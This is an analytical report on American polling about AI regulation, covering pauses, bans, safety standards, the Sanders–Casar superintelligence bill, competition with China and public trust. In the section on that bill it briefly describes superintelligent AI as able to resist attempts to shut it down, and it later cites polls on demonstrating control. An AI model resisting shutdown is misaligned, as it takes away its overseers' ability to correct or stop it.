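Most Americans want limits on AI development, and they support mandatory safety standards most consistently. A majority also supports a ban when the only alternative is no regulation, but far more people choose safety standards than a ban when both are offered.

The policies that pollsters ask about come in four main kinds:

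- A ban makes it illegal to build some type of AI, either for good or until its developers meet a condition.
- A pause halts work on more powerful AI for a while, typically until there are new rules or safety tests.
- A slowdown lets the work go on at a lower speed.
- Safety standards let companies build what they like as long as they meet certain requirements, such as passing independent tests.

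These policies can overlap. A ban that lasts until research proves AI safe is hard to tell from a pause with no end date, and a safety standard that no company knows how to meet would work as a ban.

### Pace and pause questions from autumn 2026

Five polls from September 2026 asked about the speed of AI development or about stopping it. Korean journalist 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the Quinnipiac poll's field dates and sample size, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives that poll's two least popular answers. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll, published in October, used a probability panel.

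| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
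| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Stopping AI or slowing it down | Very few want to stop it completely, and the general preference is to slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Data for Progress | September, more than 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

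The Quinnipiac poll offered both stopping and slowing down as options, and slowing down won by 17 points. Politico's poll had no slowdown option, and 48% of respondents chose a pause.

These two results are compatible. If Quinnipiac's respondents had faced Politico's choice, those who wanted to stop (30%) would presumably have chosen the pause, and those who wanted the current pace or a faster one (19%) would have chosen to continue. To match Politico's figures, the 47% who wanted a slowdown would then have to split into about 18 points for the pause, 12 for continuing and the rest for "don't know". That split seems plausible for people who weren't offered their preferred answer.

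Politico's options also combined a policy with a reason for it. As Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) paraphrases them, the reason for pausing was that AI is already advanced enough, and the reason for continuing was its significant benefits for humanity. Neither option fits someone who wants better medical AI but thinks the risks are too high for now.

Harris voters favored the pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%, according to Blaze Media. The 4-point lead among Trump voters could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 4 points even if all 2,064 respondents had voted for Trump, and it is larger because far fewer did.

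Support for a pause is much higher when it is the only proposal. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. The question attributed the idea to "some experts". Across the polls, support for stopping or pausing AI was 67% with no alternative, 48% with one and 30% with three. The Verasight poll is a year older than the others and the questions differ, but the pattern is what you'd expect if many people find a pause acceptable even though it isn't their first choice.

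The 64% in the AP-NORC poll who said AI is developing too fast can't be counted as supporters of any of the four policies, because a person can think that and still not want the government to act. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, so the 77% who wanted them to stop or slow down may include people who would prefer companies to do so voluntarily. The CBS News poll is more helpful because it was about the government's role, and more respondents wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

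### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would permanently ban developers from creating superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams describes as programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set clear safety rules and processes.

Data for Progress asked likely voters about both parts in a single question. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The results appeared a week after Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superhuman AI only a day before the results appeared, so most respondents had probably not heard about his resignation.

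It's odd that this bill got more support than Politico's pause. The bill includes a pause and adds a permanent ban, so anyone who rejects a pause ought to reject the bill too. Yet 68% of likely voters supported the bill, and only 48% of adults chose the pause a week or so later. Similarly, 63% of Republicans supported the bill, while 44% of Trump voters, a similar group, chose the pause. Differences between the samples might explain a few points of the gap. The rest more likely comes from the question format, since Data for Progress's respondents could only support or oppose the bill, while Politico's could choose an attractive alternative.

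Also, some supporters probably didn't want the permanent ban. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If that share had stayed the same, at least 38 of the 68 percentage points of support would have come from people who didn't hold that view. Some may have changed their minds over the year. Others may have accepted the ban because they cared mostly about the pause and the new regulator.

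The description of superintelligence would also have made the ban easier to accept. Hardly anyone wants AI that resists being shut down, but a voter who would ban it might still allow smarter-than-human AI that shuts down when told to.

Republican support would probably fall in a real campaign, because Trump opposes slowing AI down and Republican candidates could easily attack a bill from Sanders. The 63% is good evidence that Republican voters don't object to the idea, but weaker evidence that they would keep supporting it once their party's leaders attacked it.

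### Support for safety standards

The best evidence on how people rank these policies is the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute recruited them from opt-in panels and gives a margin of error of ±4.2 points. It asked them to choose between two options at a time, in ten different pairings. (The "not sure" figures for the two pairings on safety review and drug-style review are what remains after subtraction.)

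| First option | Second option | First | Second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch approach | 68% | 20% | 12% |
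| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No local data centres | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

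In the first three rows, standards rank above a ban, and a ban ranks above no regulation. An option that beats every other option one-to-one is called a Condorcet winner. It has a fair claim to be what a group wants, because no other option on the list could win a majority against it.

The rows can also be used to estimate roughly how people would choose among all three options at once. If every respondent answered both questions about standards, at least 44% chose standards both times (78 + 66 − 100). At most 21% could consistently put the ban first, since only 21% preferred it to standards. The ban was therefore a second choice for most of the 63% who chose it over no regulation, because at least 42% of voters (63 − 21) did so without also choosing it over standards.

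Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Among Democrats, 82% preferred safety standards to no regulation and 64% preferred them to the ban. Among Republicans, the shares were 77% and 69%. Young voters were less supportive of regulation, with half of those aged 18 to 34 preferring required review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters.

People support safety standards even when they are fairly strict. In January 2025 the institute asked 1,228 people about standards that included approval from a government board before a company could release an advanced model. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose these standards and 7% chose no regulation. Questions that mention only "standards" might draw support because the word is vague and people can imagine the version they like, from a checklist to a test so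 strict that nothing passes.

Support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll is higher still, at 86% with 9% opposed, even though the question wording included the possibility that they would slow development. Since 19% wanted AI development to continue at its current pace or faster, at least 5% of adults must have held both views. They may think standards wouldn't slow development much, or would be worth the delay. At least 16% must have supported standards and also wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI for now, so some people evidently see the two as parts of one policy.

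However, slower development is a mild drawback, and for the 77% who wanted companies to stop or slow down, it would be a benefit. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would accept something they dislike, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead.

### Help for workers, and whether fear leads to restriction

Policies to help workers are popular too, though pollsters have tested them less carefully. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters supported a guaranteed jobs programme for Americans laid off because of AI, and as many supported guaranteed health care for them, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

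Both programmes would be expensive, and support might drop if people had to weigh them against higher taxes or cheaper help such as retraining. The AI Policy Institute mentioned retraining only as one of several guardrails for local data centres, alongside safety and security rules, so its results can't show how much the job protections contributed to support.

In principle, fear of losing control of AI should lead more directly to support for a ban or a pause than fear of losing jobs. A jobs programme wouldn't reassure someone who fears losing control, but someone who fears only unemployment could be happy to let companies build anything if the government helped the workers who lost out.

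Most of the published evidence linking fears about AI to support for restricting it is about jobs. CBS News reports that people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially concerned about it taking jobs, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. A general dislike of AI could produce both the fear for jobs and the wish for restriction, so this doesn't show that the fear causes the wish. A general dislike would also fit Clearer Thinking's finding that a single underlying level of concern explains much of what people say about particular risks.

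Not everyone who fears an AI catastrophe wants to halt development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI, so at least 43% were concerned but didn't choose to stop. In Politico's poll, at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity but didn't choose a pause.

Differences between the parties suggest that views on the pace of AI also depend on something besides these two fears. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans call it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Yet 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The parties disagree more about competing with other countries and minimising environmental harm. Those disagreements may explain part of the 22-point gap, and loyalty to a president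 who wants fast development may also contribute.

The pattern by age is less clear. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But in AP-NORC's September poll, under-30s were more likely than people aged 60 and over to say AI was developing too fast, by 70% to 60%, according to Pointer. The AP-NORC figure deserves more weight because opt-in samples, like the AI Policy Institute's, are least reliable for young adults. Young people may also have become more negative. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good. Their expectations about jobs have also worsened more than any other age group's, which suggests a possible link between fear for jobs and wanting AI to slow down. A pollster could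 test this by asking the same people about fear of losing jobs, fear of losing control and several policies, then checking whether each fear predicts support for a ban when the other is held constant.

### Whether a ban has public backing

Campaigners often argue that most Americans oppose superintelligence, so a ban has public backing. The first half is true if it includes conditional opposition. Getting from there to a ban takes at least four further premises:

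1. The opposition is stable.
2. It is about superintelligence, and not simply about AI in general.
3. It survives when people hear what a ban would cost.
4. It would affect how people vote.

#### Stability

Many people form their answers about superintelligence on the spot, and support for a ban has changed a lot. The AI Policy Institute found that the share who preferred a ban to no regulation rose from 48% in January 2025 to 63% in June 2026. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the rise, though a change in wording might. If support can rise that quickly, it could presumably fall as quickly.

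Americans' unease about the pace of AI has hardly changed. YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly around the start of June and 63% thought so in July. AP-NORC's figure for late September was 64%, even though the AI break-ins and Amodei's essay had come in between. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast. The change in opinion on a ban came almost entirely from people making up their minds. The share who were unsure fell from 34% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share preferring no regulation went from 18% to 17%.

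This defence works for the view that AI needs restraining, which looks stable, but less well for the ban itself, because many of its supporters only recently came to favour it.

#### Superintelligence or AI in general

Most of the autumn polls didn't mention superintelligence. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and AP-NORC about AI technology, so neither result shows support for banning superintelligence in particular. Even people who say they oppose superintelligence may just dislike AI, since opposition to expert-level AI was almost as common as opposition to superhuman AI in the 2025 survey.

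Americans do not seem to simply dislike AI, since CBS News found that very few want to stop all of it. Most expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. The share saying "never" in the 2025 survey was nearly twice as high for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI.

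So the people who distinguish superhuman AI from other powerful AI are mainly those who reject superhuman AI outright. Those who want proof of safety first seem to want it for any powerful AI. General unease is also common. In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed".

#### Costs, and competition with China

Opponents of a ban most often object that it might let China build superintelligence first. Pollsters have asked about this trade-off in several ways. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 people.

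| Date | Poll | Cautious answer | Competitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China | 14% disagree |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 50% would use the US lead to stop any country building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing | 23% would build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China |
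| December 2025 | Fox News | About 8 in 10 want careful development | About 2 in 10 want rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation | 69% call competing with China important (a separate question) |
| September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | The general preference is to slow down | Most think the US must develop AI faster than China (a separate question) |

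When polls asked people to choose between caution and speed, large majorities chose caution. The 2024 poll also found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national rivalry, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 79% of Republicans. Nine percent preferred speed.

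Support for caution does not imply support for a ban, because a country can be careful and still stay ahead. The word "careful" in the Fox News and AI Policy Institute questions makes it easy to imagine doing both. The 2024 question also linked caution to keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. When CBS News asked about China in 2026, most people wanted the United States to develop AI faster, so they are unlikely to also want a ban that left China free to continue. Politico found that nearly half of Trump voters thought the country should not fall behind others on AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax.

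Supporters of a ban can answer that it needn't be unilateral, and that nobody would fall behind if China agreed to one too. The 50% who in 2024 wanted to stop *any* country from building powerful AI seem to have had something like that in mind, although the option they chose relied on American leadership and testing rules, not on a treaty. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% were opposed, which is much less support than an off switch received. China isn't an ally, so even this doesn't show much demand for a deal with Beijing.

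The 2023 question comes closest to a real test because it put a limit on AI's power and the risk of falling behind in the same sentence, but it is three years old and an advocacy group wrote it. On current evidence, support for slowing down and for safety rules holds up when people hear the China argument, while support for a unilateral ban on superintelligence probably doesn't. A pollster would need to ask about such a ban directly to be sure.

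In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of adults put safety ahead of leading in innovation and 69% called competing with China important, so at least half held both views. They may not have noticed the conflict. A campaign over a real bill would force many of them to decide which matters more.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, drew a similar conclusion from the 2024 results. He told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people wanted development to continue with guardrails. Because his group campaigns for caution, he had no obvious motive to play down support for stopping.

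#### Elections

There is little evidence that AI decides votes. In Jain's survey of registered voters, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Politicians seem to be aware of this. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) describes how possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided taking a position on a pause.

This may change. Some Democratic strategists told the same reporters they feared the party would be unprepared on AI in 2028, and 74% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey thought AI would become a more important political issue. AI industry money may already hurt candidates. In the survey of three states, about three-quarters of voters, including roughly three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from political groups backed by AI companies or their executives.

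None of this is strong evidence about superintelligence. The 74% were predicting what will matter to the country, and they have no special insight into other voters. People can dislike corporate money in politics without wanting to ban superintelligence, and voters dislike plenty of other donors too.

However, a ban can have public backing without affecting elections. If "backing" means that most people would approve of the law, the fourth premise is unnecessary. It matters only if the argument is that politicians who refuse to support a ban will lose votes, which is usually what campaigners want politicians to believe.

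#### From opposition to a ban

Even with all four premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people who oppose building superintelligence might be satisfied with something other than a ban. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of likely voters said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Those voters would presumably accept a law requiring that demonstration. Such a law would forbid superintelligence for now, so it could be described as either a ban or a safety standard. It probably has a better claim to majority support than a permanent ban does. Someone would also have to judge whether a company had demonstrated control.

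### Whom people trust to decide

Few Americans would leave that judgement to the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Distrust was already high before the events of 2026. In August 2023, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Semafor reports that 27% of adults now trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though that figure covers any business using AI, such as a bank or a hospital chain.

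Most Americans think the government has done too little about AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 65% held this view, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

But people also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to do so, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the most confident groups, at 57%, but they may have been expressing confidence in the president more than in regulation. Among all adults, 31% approve of how Trump is handling AI and 67% disapprove, according to the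 Los Angeles Times.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, people preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They may not fully trust the government but trust the companies even less, which would make it reasonable to want more regulation. CBS News found that people saw managing AI as a job for companies and government together.

Distrust of both politicians and companies may also be why "independent" standards did so well in Quinnipiac's poll. The word lets respondents picture scientists or engineers who answer to neither. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, respondents put international scientific organisations ahead of AI companies when asked who should decide about superhuman AI. A law would have to specify who appoints and pays the experts, and some of the 86% would probably then withdraw their support.

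Most people also want states to be able to regulate AI. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted states to do so until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

### What Congress has done

Members of both parties have proposed AI bills, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterms. At a mid-September forum with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, Sanders said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, according to Common Dreams. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing, which are closer than a ban to what most voters prefer.

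Sanders promoted the superintelligence ban on 23 September, saying "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Six days later, Trump and the technology executives signed their voluntary accord. According to El Balad, it includes independent evaluations of AI models but no binding federal rules.

If the current Congress doesn't pass Sanders and Casar's bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and they would have to introduce it again. If the new Congress passed it, it would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
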